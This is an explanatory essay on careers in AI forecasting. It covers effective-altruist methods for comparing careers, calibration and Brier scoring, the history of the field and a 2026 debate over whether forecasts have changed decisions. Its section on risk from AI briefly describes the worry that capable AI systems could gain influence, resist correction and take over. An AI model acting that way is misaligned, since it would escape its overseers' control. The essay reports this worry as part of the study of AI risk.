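# Careers in AI forecasting: the effective altruist case, the roles and the objections

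## What AI forecasting is and how effective altruists compare careers

AI forecasting means estimating when and how the capabilities, uses and harms of artificial intelligence will develop, and stating how uncertain each estimate is. Several organisations that do this work have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then to act on the answer. Some effective altruists argue that AI forecasting is among the most useful careers for someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI.

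Benjamin Todd helped start the effective altruism movement in Oxford in 2011, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He also cofounded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The name is its estimate of the hours in a working life: 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The nonprofit's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which has also funded a good deal of forecasting research. The two organizations share a way of thinking about where effort should go.

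### How effective altruists compare careers

80,000 Hours starts with the problem rather than the job, and it puts numbers on problems because people judge size badly by instinct. In one study that 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* cites, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. The more technical version of the method, which Open Philanthropy first devised, is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It has three parts. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness depends on how many people, or how much money, the problem already has. Solvability, which many effective altruists call tractability, is the share of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Multiplied together, they give the good that one more person can expect to do:

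good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

Suppose that solving a problem would cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, that 100 people work on it full time, and that doubling their number would solve 1 percent of it. The 100 additional people would then cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point in total, or a thousandth of a percentage point each. To avoid multiplying very large and very small numbers, 80,000 Hours adds scores on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. The example gets 16 for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, for a total of 28. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of four points between two problems (a factor of 100) as reasonable grounds for preferring the higher-scoring one, and a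 gap of three or less as closer to a tie. It also warns that the scores are very imprecise and that different assumptions can reverse a ranking.

Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of effort produces about the same progress. On that assumption, the thousandth person adds about a tenth as much as the hundredth.

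Two of the organisation's cautions apply to forecasting. The first is that a narrowly defined problem tends to score higher than a broad one, so "combating malaria" looks better than "global health". A comparison of AI forecasting with the whole of AI safety is likely to be distorted in the same way. The second is that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for avoiding a problem. If few institutions pay for AI forecasts, they might undervalue them, or they might have little use for them.

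After identifying a promising problem, effective altruists consider personal fit, which is how well someone is likely to do in a job compared with others who might hold it. *How to find the right career for you*, by 80,000 Hours, treats fit as a multiplier. A person's impact is the impact of an average person in the job multiplied by how much better or worse than average this person would be. As evidence that the multiplier can be large, 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in a range of fields in which the top tenth of performers made about half of the contributions and the bottom half only about 15 percent. Some of that spread is luck, as the guide admits, and a personality test can't predict where someone will fall in it. Still, a person may do more good in a less pressing area that suits them than in a more pressing one that does not.

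The last criterion is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. The standard example is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have held the post and saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's counterfactual impact is smaller than 100 lives. Counterfactual impact can also be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to perform CPR and revives the patient, but causes a spinal injury that the paramedics would have avoided.

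Some early readers took this idea too far and concluded that a good job at a good organisation was worth almost nothing, because another applicant would have filled it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, 80,000 Hours apologised for having encouraged that reading and said it may have put people off useful work. If the person hired had not applied, the employer might have hired nobody, or someone much worse. The runner-up, once turned down, is also free to do something useful elsewhere. So being replaceable does reduce the value of taking a job, but by an uncertain amount that varies from one job to the next.

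### What risk from AI means

When effective altruists speak of risk from AI, they mostly mean civilisation-scale harm, and only secondarily the faults of today's products. 80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI systems first on its list of the world's core problems. The worry is that people will build very capable systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended, and that these systems will gain influence and resist correction. Related dangers include catastrophic misuse (a person using AI to help make a biological weapon, for example), a small group using AI to seize extreme power, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over one decision after another until they no longer control the outcome. People disagree about how likely any of this is and how soon it could happen. Much of the argument depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level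 of capability. One such level is transformative AI, which would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Another is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

### Two strands of forecasting

Judgmental forecasting consists of collecting, scoring and combining people's probability estimates. It begins with a question worded precisely enough to prevent disputes about the answer, such as "Will any company announce, before 1 January 2029, that it has trained an AI model with more than 10^28 arithmetic operations?" Each forecaster gives a probability and revises it as news comes in. An organiser combines the estimates, often by taking an average or a median, and scores each forecaster against the outcome after the deadline.

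Forecasters state probabilities as numbers because words are less precise. Coefficient Giving observes that "probably" might mean a 60 percent chance to one person and 90 percent to another. Many political predictions are even vaguer. For example, a supporter of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran could say that it would underscore American leadership, and no later event could prove them wrong.

Trend researchers instead measure the inputs and outputs of AI development, such as computing power, spending and test scores, and extend the pattern forward. The founders of Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this for the computing power used to train AI models, gathering figures for more than 100 models from across the history of the field. The extrapolation is simple. If the computing power behind the largest models doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in a year and sixteenfold in two. It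 is harder to judge whether the doubling will continue, given limits on money, chips and electricity, and what the extra computing power will enable a model to do.

Work in each strand helps the other. A forecaster answering the question about 10^28 operations should look at the trend first, and a researcher with a trend still needs judgment to estimate how likely it is to break.

### Calibration and the Brier score

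Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70 percent chance and about 70 of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Most people are overconfident, and events they call 99 percent certain fail to happen far more than 1 percent of the time.

The Brier score, a fuller measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful benchmark.

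Calibration alone is not enough. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 0.8 for five of the events, four of which happen, and 0.2 for the other five, one of which happens. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, because the forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. Someone who believes an event has an 80 percent chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming certainty.

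Forecasters can be graded only once the outcome is known. That will happen soon for a question about next year's largest training run, but a question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 will not be resolved in time to grade anyone working today.

### How the field grew

Modern judgmental forecasting owes most to the psychologist Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* reports that between 1984 and 2003 he ran small tournaments in which 284 experts made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. The experts often did only slightly better than chance and usually lost to simple rules that extended past trends. Those with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues.

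These results alarmed people in US intelligence. Their research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), responded with a forecasting contest, which Tetlock entered with a team called the Good Judgment Project. The team ran experiments on its own forecasters and found that an hour of online training improved accuracy, partly by teaching people to ask how often similar events had happened before. Forecasters also did better in groups that shared information. The project put its most accurate 2 percent, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. They pulled further ahead of the people who had narrowly missed selection, whereas they should have slipped back towards the average if their first-year success had been luck.

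Tetlock says the project beat the contest's official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. The better-known claim, that superforecasters were 30 percent more accurate than intelligence officers with classified information, is less well supported. Open Philanthropy traces it to a single news article. The contest's questions were about geopolitics, mostly over short periods, so the results show that forecasting skill exists but not that it carries over to AI.

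Open Philanthropy began making grants related to forecasting in 2015. In March 2016 it recommended $500,000 for Philip Tetlock's work, arguing that the area was important, neglected and tractable, the criteria it used to compare causes. It also called the grant speculative and saw a reasonable chance that little would come of it. The grant was meant to make public debate more accountable by turning pundits' vague claims into numbers, and did not concern AI. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock’s “Making Conversations Smarter, Faster” Forecasting Project* (2017) describes a later grant of $1,550,000 to support a system of collaborative reasoning. Another $275,000 went towards Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania Forecasting Tournament Planning*, which was closer to AI forecasting because the planned tournament would deal with distant and sometimes hard-to-define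 events.

Effective altruists then began recommending forecasting as a career. 80,000 Hours (2021) first published its career review, *Forecasting research and implementation*, on 19 October of that year, and now rates the career "Recommended". Two new employers appeared in 2022. Seven researchers founded Epoch AI to study trends in machine learning and work out when and how transformative AI might arrive. In December, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced its launch, with Tetlock as chief scientist. Its staff had just finished a tournament in which more than 200 subject experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity over the coming century. They wrote that forecasting had yet to realise its potential as a tool for decisions.

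Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official area of grantmaking in early 2024, although Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, acknowledged that the team did not yet know which type of project was most promising. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* reports a total of 31 grants and more than $44 million. The organisation was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It is keeping the forecasting fund's page online only until the end of 2026, as a record of the fund's work, which suggests that it does not plan to expand the programme.

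80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but in 2025 it announced that it would put nearly all its new effort there. It did so partly because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, and partly because it thought people had limited time to shape the laws and norms around it. One commenter objected that the movement was losing a trusted starting point for people drawn to other causes, and would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. The staff called the change a bet that might not pay off, and said they still did not think everyone should work on AI.

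### The decision

Someone weighing this career has to decide whether to spend years on it or on another way of reducing risk from AI, such as technical research or policy. It makes sense to check the points that could defeat the case for everyone before those that depend on the individual. The person can first examine what the argument for the career claims, then look for decisions that forecasts have changed, since an accurate forecast does no good if nobody uses it. They can then check how accurate AI forecasts are, and how much one more forecaster would add to those already at work. If the case still holds, the remaining questions are practical: what kind of work to do, which employer to trust, whether AI systems will soon do the job, and how to test one's fit and get hired.

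## Stating the argument for the career

Supporters defend forecasting in different ways, but the case for making a career of it comes down to four premises:

1. Important decisions about AI depend on when and how it develops.
2. Forecasting methods answer those questions better than the judgment deciders would otherwise use.
3. The people who make the decisions will use the forecasts.
4. One more capable person makes the forecasts better.

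All four premises have to hold, so moderate doubts compound. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, should give the whole argument about 24 percent (0.7⁴). A career with a one in four chance of mattering could still beat the alternatives if enough is at stake. The argument also rests on the assumption that better-informed people will make safer decisions, but a government that learns powerful AI is close could race to build it first instead of preparing for it.

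### What would make each premise false

Decisions about AI would not depend on forecasts if the best action were the same under all of them. Protecting AI models from theft, for example, might be worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. The value of information is how much having it is expected to improve a decision, and it is zero when the information can't change what anyone does.

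Suppose a person is choosing between a slow project, such as founding a research institute, and a quick one. The slow project does 10 units of good if transformative AI comes late and none if it comes early. The quick project does 6 units either way. If the person sees a 30 percent chance of early arrival, the slow project is worth 7 units on average, and it remains the better choice until that chance passes 40 percent. A forecast that could only move the estimate to 20 or 35 percent is therefore worth nothing to this person, however accurate it is. Suppose instead that a forecast has a one-in-four chance of moving the estimate to 60 percent and will otherwise move it to 20 percent. That forecast is worth half a unit, because one time in four the person would switch projects and expect 6 units of good instead of 4. Forecasters therefore need to look for decisions that a small change in the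 estimate would reverse, as well as important ones.

Forecasting methods might also fail to beat the judgment they are supposed to replace. AI company staff, for example, see unreleased models and internal results that outside forecasters do not. The methods may also suit some subjects better than others. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* quotes Ben Landau-Taylor of Bismarck Analysis, who writes that predictions about the arrival of AGI are very far from meeting the conditions under which combining forecasts is useful. He credits the point to Tetlock and two colleagues, who are themselves sympathetic to forecasting.

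Decision-makers might ignore the forecasts or receive them after making up their minds. Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, a tool whose fans look for problems to solve with it. Abramovitch was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. Eva Vivalt, who helps run a platform for predicting the results of social science research, views forecasting more favourably, but she still expects the vast majority of institutions that show an interest in forecasts to do nothing substantive with them.

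The last premise fails if the field is short of something other than forecasters. When 200 people have already estimated a probability, the 201st estimate barely changes the average. A newcomer would have to bring something scarcer, such as original data, a better question or the trust of a decision-maker.

### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

80,000 Hours says that forecasting may be the best way for people well suited to it to have a social impact. But it bases its "Recommended" rating on what it calls a medium-depth investigation, and its review is mostly about how institutions make decisions. It argues that a few people in government often make judgment calls on matters as serious as going to war, that human judgment is flawed in several ways, and that better foresight would help with almost every other problem. It wants people to develop and test techniques such as calibration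 training, and to get the proven ones adopted where they matter most. It mentions AI as one area of catastrophic risk, alongside nuclear weapons and pandemics.

The review's list of recommended organisations has the same slant. It has six entries:

- AI Impacts, which studies progress in machine intelligence
- The Decision Lab, an applied research firm
- Good Judgment, a company that Tetlock cofounded and that sells superforecasters' predictions
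- Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from its users
- Coefficient Giving
- The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which does research on forecasting and writes software for it

The list omits FRI and Epoch AI. It also omits METR, which measures what AI models can do; the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development; and Forethought, a research group concerned with very rapid AI progress. It therefore leaves out much of the AI forecasting field.

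A newer review, 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, comes closer to the subject. Published in April 2026 after an in-depth investigation, it covers research on the largest questions about humanity's future, especially the future of AI. Its list of employers includes Forethought and the AI Futures Project, but still not FRI, Epoch AI or METR. 80,000 Hours thinks that probably only dozens of people do AI-related work of this kind full time, so one more person could contribute a lot. It also warns that these researchers may struggle to influence decision-makers and often can't check their conclusions against reality. It considers forecasting skill helpful for this research but not always essential.

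Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was more guarded. In 2023 he listed forecasting among eight kinds of work that could help if AI makes this the most important century in history. He said he was "intrigued" by Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy had funded, Good Judgment, which it had hired, and similar groups. He thought it would help people make decisions if they had good answers to questions such as when AI systems will be powerful enough to defeat all of humanity, but such questions seemed to him very hard to answer with these groups' methods. He was more enthusiastic about information security, and about research that directly tests how dangerous AI systems might become.

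Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, gives the fullest recent defence in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026), a reply to Abramovitch. He argues that people are making very strong claims about what AI will soon do, and that someone should test those claims rigorously. Governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, and he thinks it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose expectations to trust. He also thinks the next few years will settle many of the disagreements. Rosenberg discloses that his organisation depends on this funding. He has been underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI progress, and he says he is uncertain whether forecasting research will have enough impact.

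### Decisions that a forecast could change

An individual's career plan is the simplest case. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, considers whether to write a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, allowing for AI timelines changes which option is best about half the time.

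How often it does so depends on whose forecast the person believes. One commenter on Ord's essay puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years at 50 percent, and thinks most people should plan for an early arrival, partly because work aimed at short timelines tends to stay useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Benjamin Todd said that some of the people with the best records of forecasting AI saw a 10 percent chance of automated AI research that year. He still did not think everyone should bet on the shortest timeline, since a new graduate has much less influence to use straight away than a senior official.

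Ord's essay also suggests a limit on what timeline forecasters can achieve. He thinks there isn't enough evidence to determine the date, and that the uncertainty will probably remain until the events are upon us. His own 80 percent range runs from 3 years to 100. If he is right, forecasters will seldom change a well-informed person's estimate much. They may do more good by persuading people who are sure of a particular year to plan for several possible dates. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports Ord's view that a community should spread its work across the plausible dates, with each person free to specialise.

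A funder faces a similar choice with more money. Grants to established research teams can pay off quickly, while programmes that train new researchers take years. In *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, two Forethought researchers compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of trying to prevent an AI takeover in any of these worlds is roughly:

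chance of that world × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

They estimate that the last term is 30 to 50 percent larger in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a very early transition makes it more likely that a few people will seize extreme power. So a funder who could reduce the risk equally in both worlds should aim for 2035 unless the 2027 world is at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely. The researchers call their methods rough, and many of their inputs are guesses. They advise funders to plan for dates nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well at short notice. They recommend that experienced people who can start immediately plan for the shorter timelines. A forecast that gave much higher odds of early arrival could lead a funder to move money from training programmes to existing teams.

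Organisations that give advice instead of money make the same kind of bet. When 80,000 Hours turned its attention to AI, it acknowledged that people with different expectations about timelines might disagree with the move.

Some AI companies have built forecasts into their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties precautions to capability thresholds. One threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and in April Anthropic (2026) published a clearer definition of it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, in the technical report for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2,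 Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report concerned a single model and the filing concerned where the company's research is heading. Under a policy based only on observed capabilities, the company might well have reached the opposite conclusion. But Anthropic made this forecast itself, so the episode is better evidence that forecasts matter to AI companies than that the companies need outside forecasters.

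Ord's example for governments is the American controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The controls make more sense if transformative AI comes soon, while China still lacks the chips. If it comes in 2035, they may have backfired by giving China a strong reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to do it. Ord also worries that ministers who hear that experts disagree will pick the timeline that suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

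Rosenberg thinks the most useful forecasts for decision-makers are often conditional, such as forecasts of how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. An official choosing between two safeguards could act on the answer without knowing when AGI will arrive. Rosenberg says prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events, have no good way to produce such forecasts. FRI instead pays experts and skilled forecasters to make them.

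Forecasts also affect public debate, which in turn affects what legislators are willing to support. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues in which AI transforms the world within a few years. By the time it came out in 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. A coauthor later said that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they began, and that changing the date in a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. Ord expects some people to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the whole view was wrong. A legislator who had backed an AI safety bill because of the scenario might then stop supporting the bill. Rosenberg would rather have different groups record their predictions in advance. If economists and AI researchers disagree about how many jobs AI will replace, governments could later see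 which group was right and give its views more weight when setting policy.

### Uses that do not depend on a single decision

In 2022 Linch Zhang, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, drew up a broader list of ways forecasting could help the long-term future. He thought the easiest to try was for researchers to hand over the questions in their work that others could forecast, though he expected only moderate benefits. Skilled forecasters might answer some of these questions better than the researchers could, and their time usually costs less.

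More ambitiously, grantmakers could ask forecasters to predict, before a project is funded, what a team of evaluators would conclude five years later about how much it had reduced the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. If the predictions were good, a funder would know roughly what the evaluators would find before spending the money. Zhang did not think existing forecasting systems were ready for this, but he saw no reason in principle why it couldn't work.

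Large tournaments could also train and identify talented people. Organisations could hire those who did well, even if nobody acted on the forecasts. This benefit depends on a hunch, which Zhang partly shared, that people who are good at short-range forecasting also tend to be good at work such as research and grantmaking.

His case for forecasting as outreach is weaker. He argued that if respected superforecasters published estimates of the risk of human extinction, students and policymakers would have a clear reason to take the subject seriously. He added the condition that the estimates should not look crazy to effective altruists who care about the long-term future. That would make the forecasts closer to advertising than to research, because they would be welcome only when they supported what their sponsors already believed.

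Zhang called accurate long-range forecasting "the dream", but did not know how to get much better at it, or how to tell efficiently whether a method was working. He put the chance that efforts to improve the public's reasoning would do more good than harm at about 60 percent, while many people he spoke to sounded closer to 80 or 90 percent. He worried that people trying to reduce catastrophic risks, who currently reason about the future unusually well, would lose that advantage if everyone else caught up.

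### Why crowd forecasts can be hard to act on

Lifland was a keen user of Metaculus and similar forecasting sites before he worked on *AI 2027*. In 2021 he wrote that he knew of few cases in which a crowd's forecasts had shaped an important decision. He argued that for this to happen, someone has to write questions whose answers bear on the decision, the forecasts have to be accurate and trusted, and the decision-maker has to be willing to use them.

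Lifland thought forecasting questions were very hard to write. Open Philanthropy and Metaculus had run a well-funded tournament on AI progress, but most of the skill in the round he described seemed to lie in extending past trends, and each question drew only 25 to 35 forecasters. It was also hard to see how the answers would change what anyone did. For questions about the distant future, readers had little reason to trust a date for transformative AI without the reasoning behind it. He suggested finding two people who disagree, such as one who expects transformative AI by 2030 and another who expects it after 2100, and asking about an event in the next year or two on which their views conflict. The result would show which of them had the better picture of the world, and decision-makers could adjust their plans accordingly.

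The sites also rewarded the wrong behaviour. Their rankings gave roughly equal weight to every question, so forecasters did best by spending a little time on many of them. To climb the rankings, Lifland spent several months predicting every Metaculus question due to resolve within a year and a half. He later decided that he should have studied a few important ones in depth. Competition also discouraged people from sharing their reasons. When Lifland explained a forecast, others moved towards it and he lost his lead. The organisers of the AI tournament began requiring three comments from each participant, but mostly got short, uninformative ones.

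Lifland proposed giving important questions more weight, offering prizes for comments that changed other people's forecasts, and having forecasters compete in teams. FRI pays people directly, which avoids some of the problems these proposals address. Rosenberg agrees that forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research that explains the arguments, but adds that such research often doesn't exist yet.

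Lifland doubted that decision-makers' unwillingness to use forecasts was the main obstacle within effective altruism. He had seen organisations that wanted to use crowd forecasts but did not get any that he would have relied on himself.

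## Checking whether forecasts have changed decisions

Officials and AI companies often cite AI forecasters or ask for their advice, but very few decisions can be publicly shown to have gone differently because of a forecast. In April 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum argued at length about this lack of evidence.

The weakest evidence of a forecaster's influence is citation, when a newspaper, a report or an executive mentions the work. Access is better evidence, since an official who asks for a briefing or pays for a study probably hopes to learn something, though people also commission studies to justify what they have already decided. The best evidence is a changed decision, but someone has to know what the decision-maker had planned to do and have some reason to think that the forecast, rather than other news, caused the change.

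### The case that forecasting has little to show

In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Marcus Abramovitch writes that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and can't point to better decisions as a result. By his count, FRI has received tens of millions of dollars, and Metaculus still gets millions a year. He estimates that people have also put in thousands of person-years, including many years of spare time on prediction sites.

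Abramovitch judges forecasting by the kind of results other causes can show. Animal welfare campaigners can point to hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages, the Against Malaria Foundation to about 200,000 lives saved, and AI policy groups to bills that passed or came close. He argues that even if forecasting was a long shot worth trying, as a supporter might say, funders have to stop paying for long shots that fail.

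Abramovitch also argues that if forecasts were very useful, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, or subsidise markets on those questions. Instead, they mostly paid for websites and software. He thinks the funding has continued for cultural reasons, because forecasting is a game that suits the kind of person who joins the movement. Players get to be right when others are wrong. In his view, someone who moves a market on an AI question from 57 to 53 percent can feel that they have improved the world's understanding, when they have mainly enjoyed themselves. For most purposes, he would rather ask three smart people what they think.

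The $100 million is a rough figure that Abramovitch reached by adding up entries in a funder's spreadsheets. He agreed to correct his post after the Swift Centre, a British forecasting consultancy, told him it had never received the millions he attributed to it. His total is more than twice what Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme reported in grants, although other funders have paid for forecasting too. His complaint is about results, so it would still apply if the total were smaller.

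The comparison with hens is less fair, because it is easy to count cages but hard to count the mistakes officials avoid thanks to good forecasts. Research that has no effect also leaves nothing to count, though, so forecasters can't rely on this defence for long. Another commenter pointed out that donors who pay for AI forecasting would mostly have spent the money on other AI work, not on hens or malaria. This commenter estimated that forecasting receives perhaps $10 million a year of such money, even counting METR and the *AI 2027* scenario. For someone choosing a career, the relevant comparison is likewise with other work on AI risk.

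Both sides have a personal stake in the dispute. Abramovitch says he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He has also said he works at Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI systems meant to automate jobs. Outside work, he makes charitable grants and spends much of his time on animal welfare, which competes with forecasting for some donors' money. Josh Rosenberg, who wrote the longest reply, cofounded FRI and runs it. Abramovitch told him it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it.

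### What FRI offers in reply

Rosenberg says much of FRI's influence is confidential. By his account, FRI has informed AI companies' rules about which safeguards to adopt as their models become more capable, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British government agencies. He can say more about citations of FRI's research, which appear in the International AI Safety Report, a major survey of the evidence for policymakers, in reports from the think tank RAND, and in articles in *The Economist* and *The New York Times*. FRI has also presented to the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on the cost of legislation.

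Most of this evidence shows only that people cited the forecasts or that forecasters had access to decision-makers. The advice to AI companies may have changed what they did, but outsiders can't tell. Rosenberg says FRI has shown its case studies to its funders and asked them to judge the value. This is a real check, since funders can ask awkward questions and withdraw their money, but it isn't independent, because a good case study also makes their earlier grants look wise.

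Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the details and said they might change his mind. He also suggested estimating the value of FRI's influence by multiplying what a changed decision was worth by how much FRI raised the probability of that change. If a company's choice of a better safeguard is worth $20 million to society, and FRI's forecasts raised the chance of that choice from 50 to 55 percent, the forecasts were worth $1 million. A funder could compare that with their cost. Both inputs would be guesses, but FRI's staff would at least have to say which decision they meant and what they thought would have happened without their forecasts.

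One commenter doubted that the influence was good, arguing that the companies' safety policies are weak and that advice from superforecasters might have made them weaker. The superforecasters in FRI's work had given a very low estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI, which was the reason for the commenter's concern. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had mostly dealt with biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and subject experts tend to agree. His answer makes it less likely that superforecasters led the companies away from expert opinion, but it doesn't show that any company adopted a better safeguard.

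FRI can publicly trace one decision to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity that its staff ran before the institute's launch. Participants predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little bearing on why people disagreed about AI's effects. Rosenberg says these results helped inspire Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's public write-up cites the tournament, and FRI was told that it played a part in the idea.

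The forecast gave Open Philanthropy a reason to fund new benchmarks. If models are about to outgrow the existing tests, and high scores would not settle whether AI is dangerous, a funder that wants warning of danger needs new tests. But the tournament was only one influence, and Open Philanthropy might have acted without it, since anyone following the field could see scores rising. Open Philanthropy also already funded both forecasting and AI safety, so it was much more receptive than a government ministry would be. And it paid for more measurement, which would make people safer only if it affected some further decision.

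Rosenberg thinks it is fairer to compare FRI with think tanks, or with Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, because the benefits of such work are spread thinly over many users. Abramovitch accepts that this makes the benefits hard, though not impossible, to measure, but says the argument gives no reason to fund FRI over any other organisation with diffuse benefits. Rosenberg has promised a fuller account of FRI's impact and its theory of change, the steps by which its work is supposed to improve the world. To persuade a sceptic, that account would need a few more cases as specific as the one about benchmarks, preferably told by the people who made the decisions.

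### What people who sell or fund forecasting have seen

The Swift Centre earns most of its income from clients who want forecasts for their own decisions. Its representative in the discussion agreed with Abramovitch that forecasting has probably had too much funding, most of it misspent on platforms and research. But the centre had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central part of its policy. The representative was about to begin a secondment to an influential government committee, to help with its scenarios and forecasts. Paying clients are better evidence than grants that forecasts are useful, because clients can leave if the work doesn't help them. But they may also be paying for reassurance, or for an outsider to endorse a plan they already like.

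The founder of Cultivate Labs, who has sold forecasting systems to organisations since 2006, gives a more discouraging account. The founder's companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. According to the founder, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, never because the forecasts were too inaccurate. Managers disregarded accurate forecasts of late product launches and overspent budgets when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. This is one person's memory of their own customers, but a seller of forecasting has little reason to exaggerate how often buyers ignore it.

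Eli Lifland, by contrast, thought effective altruist organisations were willing to use crowd forecasts but lacked ones worth using. Both may be right about the institutions they know. Forecasters who hope to influence a large department may need to spend more time on its internal politics than they would at a small foundation, where they can concentrate on the quality of their work.

The founder of Cultivate Labs suggests that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect their choice. A minister might commit to funding an emergency stockpile if the estimated chance of an AI-assisted biological attack within two years rises above 5 percent. This would make the forecast harder to ignore and leave a record of what the minister would have done at a lower estimate, which most claims of influence lack.

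A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, thinks the main benefit of forecasting is often the process rather than the numbers. While investigating a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, the grantmaker asked people what it would add, and nearly all of them saw good forecasts as a side effect of a useful process. To produce a forecast, a team has to agree on the question, break its reasoning into steps and find out where its members disagree. The grantmaker, who is also a superforecaster, sees little point in paying for finer calibration, because no important institution would act differently on a 63 percent forecast than on a 65 percent one.

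If this is right, a search for decisions that a probability changed will miss much of the benefit. The case for forecasting is also harder to test, because almost any structured discussion could produce some of the same gains. A fair test would compare teams that make forecasts with teams that spend the same hours discussing the problem in another structured way.

### How to measure use

Eva Vivalt, the economist who expects most interested institutions to do nothing substantive with forecasts, proposed a way to estimate how much the rest benefit from them. People who know of confidential projects could pool what they know to estimate how much of each organisation's money passes through teams that use forecasts, and how much the forecasts change what those teams do. Suppose an agency spends $10 billion a year, teams that use forecasts control 1 percent of it, and forecasts improve the results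 of that spending by 2 percent. The gain is worth $2 million a year.

Abramovitch distrusts estimates that multiply a large sum by a small percentage, because people are bad at judging small percentages. Vivalt replied that the 1 percent in such a calculation is a share of a budget, which someone could look up, rather than a probability. The 2 percent is harder to estimate because it depends on what the teams would have done without the forecasts.

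A randomised trial could provide that number. For example, a funder could give forecasts to a random half of its programme officers and then compare the two groups' grants. In April 2026, Vivalt knew of no completed trial of this kind and was planning one on how forecasts affect decisions in her own field.

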